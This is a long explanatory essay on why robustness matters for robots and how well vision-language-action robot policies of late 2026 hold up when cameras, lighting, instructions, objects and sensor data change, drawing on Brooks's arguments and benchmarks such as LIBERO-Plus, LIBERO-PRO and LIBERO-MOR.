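Brooks refused to build an artificial world for his robots and wanted them to work in places that already existed for some other purpose. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of one of Brooks's best-known papers, treats the removal of engineered environments as one of his main proposals. Part of his reasoning, given in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, is that when a system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical actions, the designer has to make everything explicit, and any shortcut directly reduces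 what the system can do. In a room built to suit the program, a shortcut may do no harm, and the designer may not notice having taken it. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling took a similar approach at Shakey's old institute, where they ran a robot called Flakey in unaltered offices close to where Shakey's special rooms had been.

Brooks simplified the task rather than the surroundings. The first layer of control in his robot Allen let it sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry away without hitting anything. Allen could do this among people and furniture. Shakey could carry out plans that Allen had no way of making, but it didn't do so in an ordinary place.

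Demonstration videos now play the role that the prepared room once did. Newman gives three reasons to distrust them: viewers may be watching the one success in a hundred attempts, someone may have arranged the scene to avoid anything the robot can't handle, and editing can make the robot look faster and more reliable than it is. Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, adds that a hidden person is sometimes steering the robot. Even without any trickery, a success is easy to film, because a program that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty (1 − 0.9^20). Newman considers public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games more informative, because teams can't choose their best take. The few recordings he had watched included impressive feats and many spectacular failures.

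A defender of Shakey could answer that science usually starts with simplified cases. Physicists studied falling bodies without air long before they could explain how a leaf falls. The prepared rooms let researchers work on planning before anyone had solved vision, and controlled conditions let them change one thing at a time. Brooks himself complained that AI researchers rarely ran controlled experiments and collected very little quantitative data. *Intelligence without Robots* argues for software test beds partly because systematic experiments are inexpensive to run there.

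This objection is largely right, but its strength depends on what the simplification leaves out. Air makes little difference to a falling hammer, so physicists could ignore it and correct for it later. For a robot in an office, recognising a half-hidden object in poor light may be most of the problem researchers set out to solve, so they can't leave it out. Researchers often can't tell in advance whether a simplification leaves out something important. A practical approach is to start in the prepared room, then restore the missing conditions and measure how much performance drops. The risk of leaving out something important is a good reason to test robustness early, but it doesn't justify Brooks's stricter policy of never preparing a room.

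### Places that nobody can arrange

A factory owner can make a robot's surroundings predictable by bolting it to the floor, keeping the lighting constant and telling staff to stay behind a fence, but a family can't do much of this at home and wouldn't want to. Newman's examples of surprises include a stuck bolt, a rotten vegetable and a child who runs into the kitchen.

There are very many such surprises, and each is rare. Brooks, in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that unless designers carefully restrict how they deploy an AI system, it will face a "long tail" of special cases that take decades to discover and fix. Discovery alone can be slow. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs in a given home once every 10,000 days on average, or about every 27 years. Every home then sees about one surprise a day. A company that observes 100 homes for ten days will record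 about 1,000 surprises, nearly all of them different, but will have seen fewer than a tenth of the kinds, so the next customer's surprise will probably be new.

Brooks goes further and calls the fixes "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence. That seems too strong as a claim about all of them, because some special cases, such as a reflective tabletop, are easy to fix once someone has noticed the cause.

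In public places, robots also encounter people who never agreed to accommodate them. Warehouse staff can learn to keep an aisle clear, but pedestrians have no obligation to make way for a delivery robot. Brooks describes hospital robots that are meant to help nurses by carrying dirty sheets and dishes. They often wait in front of the lift doors, and can block a trolley carrying a critically ill patient if they fail to detect an emergency. He also reports that driverless cars in San Francisco became notorious for blocking junctions. A hospital could, with effort, reserve a corridor for robots, but a city could hardly reserve its streets for them.

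One might object that people have long arranged the world for machines. Roads have lane markings, shops have standard shelves, and dishwasher racks hold plates in fixed positions. Designers can also choose a job for which most of the variation doesn't matter. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, is a flat disc. Its shape lets it turn on the spot without bumping into anything it wasn't already touching, and it is low enough to clean under the edges of kitchen cabinets. It can't climb steps and doesn't clean windows. It works in homes that nobody has redesigned, and it avoids most of what makes homes difficult because it only cleans floors.

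Where homes and streets can't be rearranged to suit a robot, designers can either make the robot more robust or give it a narrower job. A narrower job isn't an option for the general household helper that several companies want to sell, because customers would be paying for a machine that can do whatever needs doing. The difficulty of changing the environment is therefore a very strong reason to want robustness in general-purpose robots, but a weaker one for a floor cleaner.

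### How often can a robot ask for help?

A robot that needs a person to watch it saves little labour. To be worth its price, it usually has to work unattended, and that depends on how often a person must intervene to help, reset or stop it.

A robot that attempts one task a minute attempts 480 in an eight-hour shift. If failures are independent, the numbers are as follows.

| Success rate per task | Average failures per shift | Chance of a shift without any failure |
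|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.48 | 62% |
| 99.99% | 0.048 | 95% |

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs a person's help about 4.8 times a shift. At 99.9%, it needs help about once every two shifts. If each visit takes ten minutes, the 99% robot takes up 48 minutes of a person's shift, so one attendant could look after at most ten such robots, and only if no two ever needed help at once. With 99.9% robots, the limit would be 100. Raising the success rate by 0.9 percentage points therefore cuts the time spent helping each robot by a factor of ten.

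Brooks says that paying customers require 99.9% reliability. By his rule of thumb, a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstration to reach that level, and another ten years for each further nine. He repeated the rule in a talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025). He has spent almost five decades in robotics and sold robots in large numbers, but he doesn't offer data for the rule. The explanation is plausible, though. In a laboratory, eager graduate students will do everything they can to get the robot through its demonstration. A customer has no such help on "the 8,354th attempt", and will give up on a robot that can't be left alone.

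Long tasks make the requirement look harsher still. Suppose that clearing up after a meal takes fifty steps, that the robot succeeds at each step 98% of the time, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all fifty is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. To complete 99% of such tasks, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.98% at every step.

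People quote calculations like this to argue that household robots are hopeless, but it assumes that the robot never gets a second try. Let p be the chance of success at a step and d the chance that, after a failure, the robot notices and nothing has happened to prevent another attempt. With one retry allowed, the chance of getting through a step is

p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p at 98% and d at 50%, the chance of completing all fifty steps rises from 36% to 60%. With d at 90%, it is 89%, and if the robot notices every failure and can always try again, it is 98%, even though its first attempts are no better. Teaching a robot to notice that its gripper is empty may therefore help more than making it slightly better at grasping. Customers don't count attempts, so a robot that fumbles a mug and picks it up two seconds later probably still meets Brooks's requirement that it *appear* to work every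 time, by which he means that the user can take success for granted.

Retries have limits. If the robot smashes a mug, trying again won't fix it, so d is zero for that failure. The formula also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the gripper missed because it reached for a reflection, it will probably reach for the reflection again unless the robot tries something different.

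Multiplying the steps' success rates can also mislead when failures share a cause. Suppose the sun shines straight into the camera during 2% of meals, and every step fails during those meals and succeeds during all others. Each step still has a success rate of 98%, but the robot completes 98% of its tasks, because all the failures happen during the same few meals. How closely a real robot matches this example depends on whether its failures have lasting causes, such as light, or momentary ones, such as a slip. The success rate per step is therefore not enough to work out the success rate for the task.

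The most serious objection is that human help can be cheap. Brooks himself says, in *3 Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges". If someone in a cheap remote office can free a stuck robot in twenty seconds, five failures a shift take less than two minutes of work, and the case for 99.9% largely disappears. But remote help has to arrive in time. When the driverless cars blocked junctions in San Francisco, everyone had to wait until a remote operator dealt with the stuck vehicle. So unattended work is a good reason for robustness when help is expensive or slow. An owner who pays for each minute of help can calculate when making the robot more reliable would cost more than it saves.

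### Failures that injure people

A robot that spills boiling water on someone's hand can do lasting harm, so designers have reason to care about rare conditions even when the robot performs very well on average and help is easy to get.

The best-known illustration in AI safety research is the imaginary cleaning robot that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) to explain several kinds of accident. Cleaning methods the robot had learned on factory floors might do harm in an office, and if it had never encountered a pet, it might try to wash one. Both are examples of distribution shift. A robot learning by trial and error might also put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Such examples help people see what could go wrong, but they aren't evidence of how often it will.

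Engineers can prevent injuries without making the program better at its job. Brooks said in his 2025 talk that robotics is about deciding which forces to apply and managing the kinetic energy of the robot's parts, not about specifying motions, as newcomers think. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 4 kg forearm carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and half a joule at half that speed. A slow, light arm therefore does less harm when it hits someone, whatever caused the collision. An engineer who wants to avoid injuries might do better to limit the arm's speed than to spend a year improving its grasp of glass mugs. Better performance can even lead to more injuries in total, if a more capable robot does a hundred times as much work near people.

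This objection shows that safety doesn't require the whole program to be robust, but the protective functions still have to work in varied conditions. A robot that stops when a person comes close has to recognise that person in a dark room, in a raincoat, or crouching behind a table. Stopping isn't always safe either. Brooks reports that driverless cars sometimes strayed into the scene of a fire and stopped when their software couldn't handle the situation, sometimes on top of the fire hoses, and the firefighters had no way to move them. A designer who relies on stopping for safety therefore needs a program that can detect when stopping is unsafe.

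European law makes a similar distinction between the parts of a robot that affect safety and the rest. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness, among other things by withstanding errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. But this requirement will mostly apply to robots through the EU's separate Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, amended the AI Act so that its high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements that reflect them, including those of Article 15, to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

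The Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines (EU-OSHA, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*). Its main provisions replace an older directive on 20 January 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*). As of December 2026, then, the robustness requirement for high-risk AI does not yet bind robot makers. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP, says that lawmakers have moved the obligations, not dropped them, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

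The requirements will not cover everything a robot does. Under the amended Act, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance doesn't count, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. In a mug robot, the software that detects people near the arm would probably qualify, but the software that decides which mug to fetch first probably would not, so the law would not require that part to work on a polished table.

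### A goal in itself or a means?

We can sort these reasons by imagining the benefit without the robustness. If someone could free a stuck robot instantly and at no cost, its owner would have no financial reason to pay for a robot that gets stuck less often. If an arm were too light and slow to hurt anybody, a program that failed in strange conditions would be a nuisance but not a danger. If a family were happy to keep its kitchen exactly as the robot needed it, a less robust robot would be enough. In all these cases, robustness is a means to cheaper work, fewer injuries or a robot that people can use at home, and a designer can look for a cheaper way to achieve the same thing.

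Researchers who distrust prepared rooms also value robustness as a means, in their case of getting information about the program. If performance drops when the lighting changes, they learn what the program had been relying on, which is useful even if the finished robot will only ever work under fixed lamps.

Only the argument from intelligence treats robustness as part of the goal. A researcher who wants a machine that can pursue many goals in many environments can't use a fence or an attendant instead, because the machine would still lack that ability. But such a researcher wants breadth across tasks as well as conditions, and a robot that clears mugs perfectly in every office provides only a small part of that.

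## How well do robot programs hold up when conditions change?

Many robot programs succeed in more than nine out of ten attempts under familiar conditions but fail in most attempts when someone moves a camera or starts the arm in a different pose. The same changes reduce the success rates of the best programs of late 2026 much less, but large drops still occur on harder tasks and physical robots. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where researchers can repeat a task thousands of times and change one condition at a time.

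### A test that repeats the training tasks

To compare programs, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules. The most widely used benchmark for VLAs is LIBERO, released in 2023. It has 40 tasks for a simulated one-armed robot, in four groups of ten. In the Spatial group, the arm picks up a black bowl from various places and puts it on a plate. In the Object group, it puts a different grocery item into a basket in each task. The Goal group has ten goals in a single scene, such as turning on the stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack. The Long group has tasks with several steps, such as putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. Developers train a policy on recorded demonstrations of these tasks and usually give it 50 attempts at each, or 2,000 in total.

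Many policies now succeed in more than 95% of attempts at LIBERO's test tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these are also the training tasks. The instructions, objects and backgrounds are identical, and only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A high LIBERO score is therefore good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of robustness.

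### Seven changes, one at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the same 40 tasks and varied seven conditions separately. They moved the camera, changed the arm's starting joint angles, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, replaced the textures of walls and tabletops, degraded the camera image with blur or fog, and changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects or shifting the object the arm had to pick up. The table gives success rates for three of their ten policies, all of which did well on the original tasks.

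| Condition changed | π0 | UniVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 95.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 4.3% | 59.7% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 50.3% | 37.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 71.8% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 59.1% | 85.8% |
| Background textures | 78.5% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 25.3% | 76.7% |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 34.3% | 77.1% |

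π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, almost always failed from a new starting pose but coped fairly well with a noisy image. UniVLA did much better than π0 from a new pose and much worse with noise. A buyer choosing between the two would need to know whether dirty lenses or unusual starting poses were the more common problem.

The percentages also depend on how large the changes were. Some camera changes were small, such as a turn of 2 to 10 degrees, but others doubled the camera's distance from the scene or moved it around the table by tens of degrees. Someone who knocks a camera while wiping a counter is unlikely to move it that far. The camera score averages over likely and unlikely accidents, so π0's 15.8% doesn't predict how well it would do in any particular office.

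Part of the difference between policies comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses one, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts after the outside camera moved, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera also helps to explain why some policies cope with altered light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the images from both cameras, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera's images, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. A camera a few centimetres from the object gets a similar picture under most lamps, so much of these policies' resistance to lighting changes may come from the wrist camera's position.

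In an office, several conditions usually change at once. Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 attempts for each pair. It succeeded in 85.8% of attempts with new background textures, 57.3% with a moved camera and 37.7% with both. If each change had cut success by the same proportion with or without the other, it would have succeeded in about 51% of attempts with both (0.858 × 0.573 ÷ 0.971, where 0.971 is the success rate without any change). This calculation overestimates success for all 15 pairs, though by less for most of the others. Tests that change one condition at a time are therefore likely to overstate a program's robustness.

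### Moved, swapped and missing objects

Fei and colleagues found that five policies succeeded almost as often when extra objects appeared on the table, but significantly less often when the target had moved. The policies seemed to have learned where the target usually stood instead of how to find it.

Zhou and colleagues moved the target object by increasing distances. π0 and an older vision-language-action model, OpenVLA, failed every time once the target was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5, the successor to π0, still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. In other trials, they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, and the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper anyway.

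*LIBERO-PRO*'s headline result, that policies scoring above 90% fall to 0%, holds only for some changes. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) averages the *LIBERO-PRO* results for one policy, π0.5, over the four task groups. π0.5 succeeded in 20.8% of attempts when objects swapped positions and in 0.75% when the instruction asked for a different task in a familiar scene. Its average over four kinds of change was 53.3%, so it must have averaged about 96% on the other two, reworded instructions and restyled objects. π0.5 mostly failed only when the change required a different movement from the one it had learned.

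### What happened without an instruction

The results for reworded instructions looked surprisingly good in the LIBERO-Plus tests. Rewording lowered the success rate of the ten policies by about 25 percentage points on average, less than almost any other change did. Some of the new wordings were very strange, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for the plate, but OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 81.5% of attempts.

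Fei and colleagues considered three explanations. The policy might understand language well enough to recognize the same instruction in different words. It might rely on a few keywords, although this seemed unlikely because many of the rewrites had removed them. Or it might make little use of the instruction and work out the task from the picture.

When OpenVLA-OFT was given a blank instruction, its success rate in the Object group hardly changed, even though the instruction no longer named the item to put in the basket. Its success rate dropped significantly only in the Long group.

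Next, they kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction, and counted an attempt as successful only if the arm moved the new object. Success fell almost to zero. When asked for the butter, the arm put the alphabet soup in the basket, as it had in training. When asked for the tomato sauce in another scene, it delivered the butter. The policy had looked robust to changes in wording because the words had little effect on its actions. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm likewise made nearly the same movement as before.

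This was possible because the scenes in the Object group are distinctive enough to identify the task. If every picture with a certain arrangement of groceries comes with a demonstration of someone moving the soup, a policy can learn to move the soup whenever that arrangement appears, without using the instruction.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the models ignore their instructions is too strong. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene, so a model can't tell from the picture which one to do. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 53.2% of attempts in this group, compared with 99.0% in the Object group, so it evidently used the words when the picture wasn't enough. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added one distracting clause to the otherwise unchanged instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 92.5% to 0.5%, which wouldn't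 have happened if it ignored text. Five of the seven policies in that test lost far less, so not all VLAs are this sensitive to distracting clauses.

This is why a test of the mug robot needs requests for the white mug as well as new ways of asking for the blue one.

### A tiny policy with a nearly perfect score

If an instruction mainly tells a policy which of 40 memorised tasks to repeat, a number from 1 to 40 should work just as well. Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) built the policy in *MINERVA* on this assumption. It can't process language and receives a task number instead of an instruction. Its small vision network is trained only on the LIBERO demonstrations. One version has 0.99 million parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network), compared with about 4.1 billion in π0.5.

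The small policy succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 attempts on LIBERO. The version of π0.5 that Sendai and colleagues used for comparison had a reported score of 97.5%, from 400 attempts. This difference may be due to chance, because when they trained the same small policy three times from different random starting values, its scores ranged from 94.6% to 96.75%.

They also checked that the number selected the task. When they swapped the numbers within each group and left the rest of the policy unchanged, success fell to 6.5%. They then gave all ten tasks in each group the number of the group's first task. In three of the four groups, the arm succeeded in about one attempt in ten, as expected if it always performed the first task. It did better in the Object group, probably because the distinctive scenes helped it recognise the task despite the wrong number.

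On a sample of the LIBERO-Plus tests, a small policy succeeded in 60.3% of attempts from a new starting pose, 18.5% with a moved camera, 4.7% with new background textures and 2.2% with altered light. A version with five times as many parameters reached only 6.5% in altered light. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 88.7% of the LIBERO-Plus lighting tests, although it and the small policy score almost the same on the original LIBERO tests (96.75% and 97.1%). A buyer who saw only the original scores would not know that one of the two policies almost always fails when the lighting changes.

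The comparison shows that a small policy trained on much less varied images can pass the standard test. It doesn't prove that size makes a policy robust to light, because the large policies differed in both size and training images. Small policies can still be useful. This one takes about ten milliseconds on a laptop processor to choose its next movements, and its sensitivity to lighting might never matter in a closed cell with fixed lamps.

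The policy's LIBERO-Plus score for reworded instructions is misleading. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts, but only because the researchers converted each new wording into the correct task number before the policy received it.

### Scores in late 2026

When Fei and colleagues published the final LIBERO-Plus set of 10,030 changed tasks in October 2025, the best policy not trained on such changes was OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 69.6% of attempts. Several policies have since passed 80%. *ZimaBlue* (Joy Future Academy, 2026) reports 86.7% for a policy that learned to predict what happens next in video, much of it first-person, before learning to control a robot. *MachEmbodied-U0* (Li Auto, 2026) reports 82.5% for its policy ME-U0, which succeeds in 99.0% of attempts on the original tasks. Neither score involved training on the LIBERO-Plus changes.

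The table below compares them with two others, using the success rates that Joy Future Academy and Li Auto give for each of the seven changes.

| Policy | Average over the seven changes | Changes with at least 90% success | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZimaBlue | 86.7% | 4 of 7 | 58.1% (camera) |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 85.8% | 3 of 7 | 55.1% (starting pose) |
| π0.5 | 85.2% | 2 of 7 | 73.6% (starting pose) |
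| ME-U0 | 83.1% | 2 of 7 | 70.2% (camera) |

ME-U0's average here is slightly higher than the 82.5% Li Auto reports, because the table gives equal weight to each of the seven changes, while Li Auto gives equal weight to each test task. By Li Auto's method, ZimaBlue would score about 85.9%.

If each kind of change counts as one condition, the middle column is R(t) at t = 0.9. ZimaBlue leads on that measure and on the average, but π0.5 has the best worst-case result. π0.5 would probably be the better choice in a canteen where people often knock the camera, since it succeeds in 78.4% of the camera tests, compared with 58.1% for ZimaBlue. Further training on variations like those in the test raised ZimaBlue's camera score to 95.4% and its average to 92.0%.

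Whether a policy trained on the changes matters when comparing published scores. Li Auto's comparison doesn't separate policies on this basis, so its 89.0% score for another model, Qwen-RobotManip, may not measure the same thing as ZimaBlue's lower score.

The test tasks were also selected. Fei and colleagues began with 14,000, removed those that all or most of their models had solved, and balanced the rest across the kinds of change. This makes policies easier to tell apart but lowers their scores. Even if ZimaBlue could do every task they removed, its success rate over the original 14,000 would be only about 90%. A good policy in late 2026 therefore still fails at least one in ten of these simulated tasks. The scores also come from developers testing their own policies.

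### Why LIBERO-MOR gives lower scores

Chen and colleagues report much larger losses for seven policies on the same 40 tasks, with success rates falling from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. π0.5 averages about 85% on LIBERO-Plus but only 62.7% in their tests.

One reason is that LIBERO-MOR covers problems that LIBERO-Plus leaves out. Its 22 perturbations, each at three strengths, include errors in the arm's information about its own position and faults in the commands sent to its motors. The table gives π0.5's success rate under some of the most damaging perturbations.

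| Perturbation | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands arrive 1, 3 or 5 steps late | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |
| Reported gripper position is off by typically 1, 3 or 5 cm | 68.5% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Something covers 10%, 20% or 40% of the image | 62.0% | 45.0% | 21.5% |
| Motion blur | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |

Late commands did more harm than missing ones in all seven policies. When a fifth of its commands never reached the arm, π0.5 still succeeded in 72.5% of attempts. Late commands are probably worse because they were chosen for a position the arm has already left, whereas after a missing command the policy can choose a new movement based on where the arm is now.

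Some policies depend heavily on information that others can do without. With no data about the arm's joints and gripper, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of attempts, about as many as when a tenth of that data was missing. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 61.0% to 6.5%. So a loose cable to a joint sensor could disable one robot but barely affect another that had seemed just as good.

But the choice of perturbations can't explain all of the difference between the benchmarks. π0.5 succeeds in 96.2% of the LIBERO-Plus lighting tests. In LIBERO-MOR, its success rate fell from 97.0% on the original tasks to 74.0% after a very slight change in brightness, and stayed at about 75% when the change was several times larger. Light compression of the camera images, which a person would barely notice, also lowered it to 74.5%. Surprisingly, π0.5 did better with five extra objects on the table (93.0%) than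 with one (75.5%).

It is hard to attribute a loss to a change in conditions if the loss appears after the slightest change and then doesn't grow. Something else may have differed between the original and perturbed attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a stronger perturbation might sometimes do less harm than a weaker one, but they don't explain the sudden initial drop. This drop matters because, at the mildest brightness setting, it is already about two-thirds as large as π0.5's average loss over the whole benchmark. Until someone finds the cause, it is safer to rely on the decline in success from mild to strong perturbations than on the overall fall from 97.0% to 62.7%.

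### Harder tasks

Both benchmarks start from tasks that good policies almost always complete. RoboDojo, a newer set of 42 simulated tasks, is much harder. Twelve of its tasks come in a standard and a randomised version, and Li Auto's comparison gives results for 14 policies on both. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in each version, at 28.0% on the standard tasks and 6.0% on the randomised ones. π0.5 fell from 14.9% to 1.4%, and ME-U0, which scores 99.0% on LIBERO, fell from 19.1% to 1.3%.

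These losses are proportionally far larger than those on LIBERO-Plus. A policy that can barely do a task may fail when the scene changes. The high scores on LIBERO-Plus therefore apply only to tasks as easy as LIBERO's, and ME-U0 can't be expected to keep four-fifths of its performance on every task.

By contrast, the policy ZimaBlue seems to hold up well on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark with 50 tasks for two arms. It succeeded in 94.7% of attempts in standard scenes and in 94.3% with randomised backgrounds, lighting, tabletops and object positions. However, it had trained on demonstrations from both kinds of scene. Such a policy would still count as robust in a workplace that varied no more than the randomised scenes, but the result is much weaker evidence of robustness in a workplace that varies in other ways.

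### Models that reason before they move

The policies described so far learned their movements mainly from demonstrations. A newer approach puts a general-purpose reasoning model in control. The model receives camera images, reasons in words about what to do, and outputs the next position for the gripper. Ordinary control software moves the arm there, and the process repeats with new images. Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations, to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to work this way.

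On the original LIBERO tasks, the paper's model succeeded in 74.4% of attempts, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, reached 80.6% with the same controls at its highest reasoning setting. The ranking reverses when the tasks are changed.

| Test | Reasoning model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 74.4% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swap positions | 57.5% | 20.8% |
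| LIBERO-PRO, different task in a familiar scene | 57.4% | 0.75% |

When π0.5 is given a new task in a scene from its training, it tends to repeat the task it learned there. The reasoning model usually attempts the new task but still fails more than two times out of five. On LIBERO-Plus, where most of the changes affect what the robot sees rather than what it has to do, the two lost about the same amount, 12.2 points for the reasoning model and 11.2 for π0.5. π0.5 also stayed ahead when the researchers only reworded the instruction or restyled the objects. Which program is more robust therefore depends on whether the change requires a different movement.

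Tang and colleagues took π0.5's results from other publications instead of running it themselves, so small differences between the two programs deserve little weight. But the gap between 57.4% and 0.75% is far too large for that to matter. Some evidence suggests that the advantage extends beyond LIBERO. On RoboLab-120, a benchmark that none of the compared programs had trained on, a later version of the reasoning model succeeded in 37.3% of attempts, compared with 28.0% for a version of π0.5 trained on real-robot data. Tang and colleagues also report that agents built on GPT-6 Astra have outperformed the best earlier policies on RoboDojo.

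Even on a very fast chip, the model spends about 4.3 seconds reasoning before each move. An office table may change during that delay, unlike a simulated one. At a setting that cuts the model's reasoning by almost three-quarters, its success rate on LIBERO drops from 74.4% to 21.9%.

### Trials on physical robots

Tang and colleagues also tested their model on a real two-armed robot, a type it had never controlled in training. They had trained it in simulation on two tasks, lifting an object by 10 cm and using a set square to push three blocks into line. The real trials covered ten objects and five block scenes, with two attempts at each. The model succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 after training on LIBERO alone and none before its robot training.

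Moving from simulation to hardware changes the images, the physics and the robot's body at once, so 18 successes without any practice on real robots is a good result. But the researchers gave the model a description of the robot and its cameras, used one fixed wording for each job, and made no deliberate changes to the light or the surroundings. The trials show that the skill can transfer to a physical robot, but not how well it would work in a second laboratory or whether π0.5 would have done better on the same machine.

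Li Auto offers weaker evidence about ME-U0. It describes three real tasks on types of robot that were already in the training data. In one task, the robot places the number 20 to complete the sum 3 + 17 = 20. Li Auto does not report how many attempts or failures there were, so the success rate is unknown.

Joy Future Academy ran the most informative of the physical tests, because it changed the conditions on purpose. It used a single arm and twelve tasks, with ten attempts at each. None of the policies had been trained on demonstrations of these tasks in these scenes. Eight tasks took place in ordinary laboratory conditions. For the other four, the testers added distracting objects and either glare and flashing lights around an air fryer and a toaster or an unfamiliar tablecloth under bread and bowls. The camera positions, instructions and method of resetting the scene were the same for every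 policy.

| Policy | Ordinary conditions (8 tasks) | Changed conditions (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| ZimaBlue | 87.9% | 57.5% |
| π0.5 | 65.4% | 32.5% |
| DreamZero | 61.7% | 37.5% |

ZimaBlue did well in ordinary conditions. It opened the air fryer in all ten attempts, closed a microwave in nine and put 28 of 30 toys where they belonged. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so the fairer comparison is on the four that appear in both, which involve the air fryer, toaster, bread and bowls. On those, ZimaBlue fell from 35 successes in 40 attempts under ordinary conditions to 23 under changed ones. The largest drop was on the air fryer task, from ten successes to five.

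In simulation, ZimaBlue succeeded in 98.0% of the LIBERO-Plus tests with altered light. This result was a poor predictor of its performance under real glare, although the physical tests also added clutter, so the lighting may not explain all the failures. Some failures also involved contact, which changes of lighting in a simulator don't test. The gripper caught the tablecloth, pushed the target away or lost its hold. In other failures, the arm completed part of the job correctly but didn't go on to the next step.

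Reaction speed also seems to have mattered. ZimaBlue combines a large, slow network with a small one that keeps adjusting the movement to new images. In changed conditions, the full system succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts, while the slow network alone succeeded in only 12. This is consistent with LIBERO-MOR, where late commands worsened performance.

The developer chose the changes and tested its own policy against rival policies on one type of robot. Ten attempts per task are too few to tell a 50% success rate from a 70% one. Someone reset the scene between attempts, so the trials don't measure how long the arm could work alone. At one task a minute, a success rate of 87.9% would mean about 58 failures in an eight-hour shift, and 57.5% would mean about 204. Both rates are far below the 99.9% that Brooks says customers require.

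## How is a robot program made more robust?

Designers can make a robot program more robust in several ways. They can have the robot measure and correct its errors as it works, or keep simple behaviours running underneath complicated ones. They can train its policy in more varied conditions or on the real task. They can also program the robot to detect signs of failure and respond. These methods address different problems, so engineers often combine them.

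### Measuring the error and correcting it

A feedback loop, like the one that keeps a gripper on its planned path, works well for unpredictable errors that a sensor can detect, such as a handle 2 cm lower than expected.

A feedback loop can also respond to force instead of position. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that had to fit a socket over a bolt when the two were out of line. Under rigid control, the arm keeps pushing towards its commanded position whatever it hits. With force feedback, it gives way when it meets resistance. In 20 attempts with each method, feedback cut the average peak force from 163 to 50 newtons, and none of the attempts with feedback triggered a safety stop. The collisions were gentler, but these figures don't establish whether the robot fitted more bolts.

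Li, Zenkri and colleagues (2024), in *A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems*, used feedback in nearly every part of a robot that opens lockboxes. A lockbox is a mechanical puzzle in which some handles won't move until others have moved. The one in this study had sliding and turning handles on a wooden wall, and one of the handles blocked a different neighbour at each end of its travel. The robot had a soft hand, a camera and a force sensor at the wrist, but no prior information about how many handles there were or how they moved.

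1. The camera moves until the handle is in the middle of the picture, then moves closer and rotates, which gives a better estimate of where to grip.
2. The hand grips the handle and wiggles it in six directions. If the handle hardly moves, the program treats it as locked.
3. If the handle does move, the program measures the direction of that movement and pushes the same way. The push produces more movement, which gives a better estimate of the direction. The hand can therefore follow a turning handle around its arc without a model of the mechanism.
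4. Throughout, the program slows the arm as the force approaches a limit of about 10 newtons, and backs off if the force exceeds it.
5. A small statistical model, updated from the last five attempts, chooses which handle to try next. It can learn, for instance, that handles near the last one are more likely to open.

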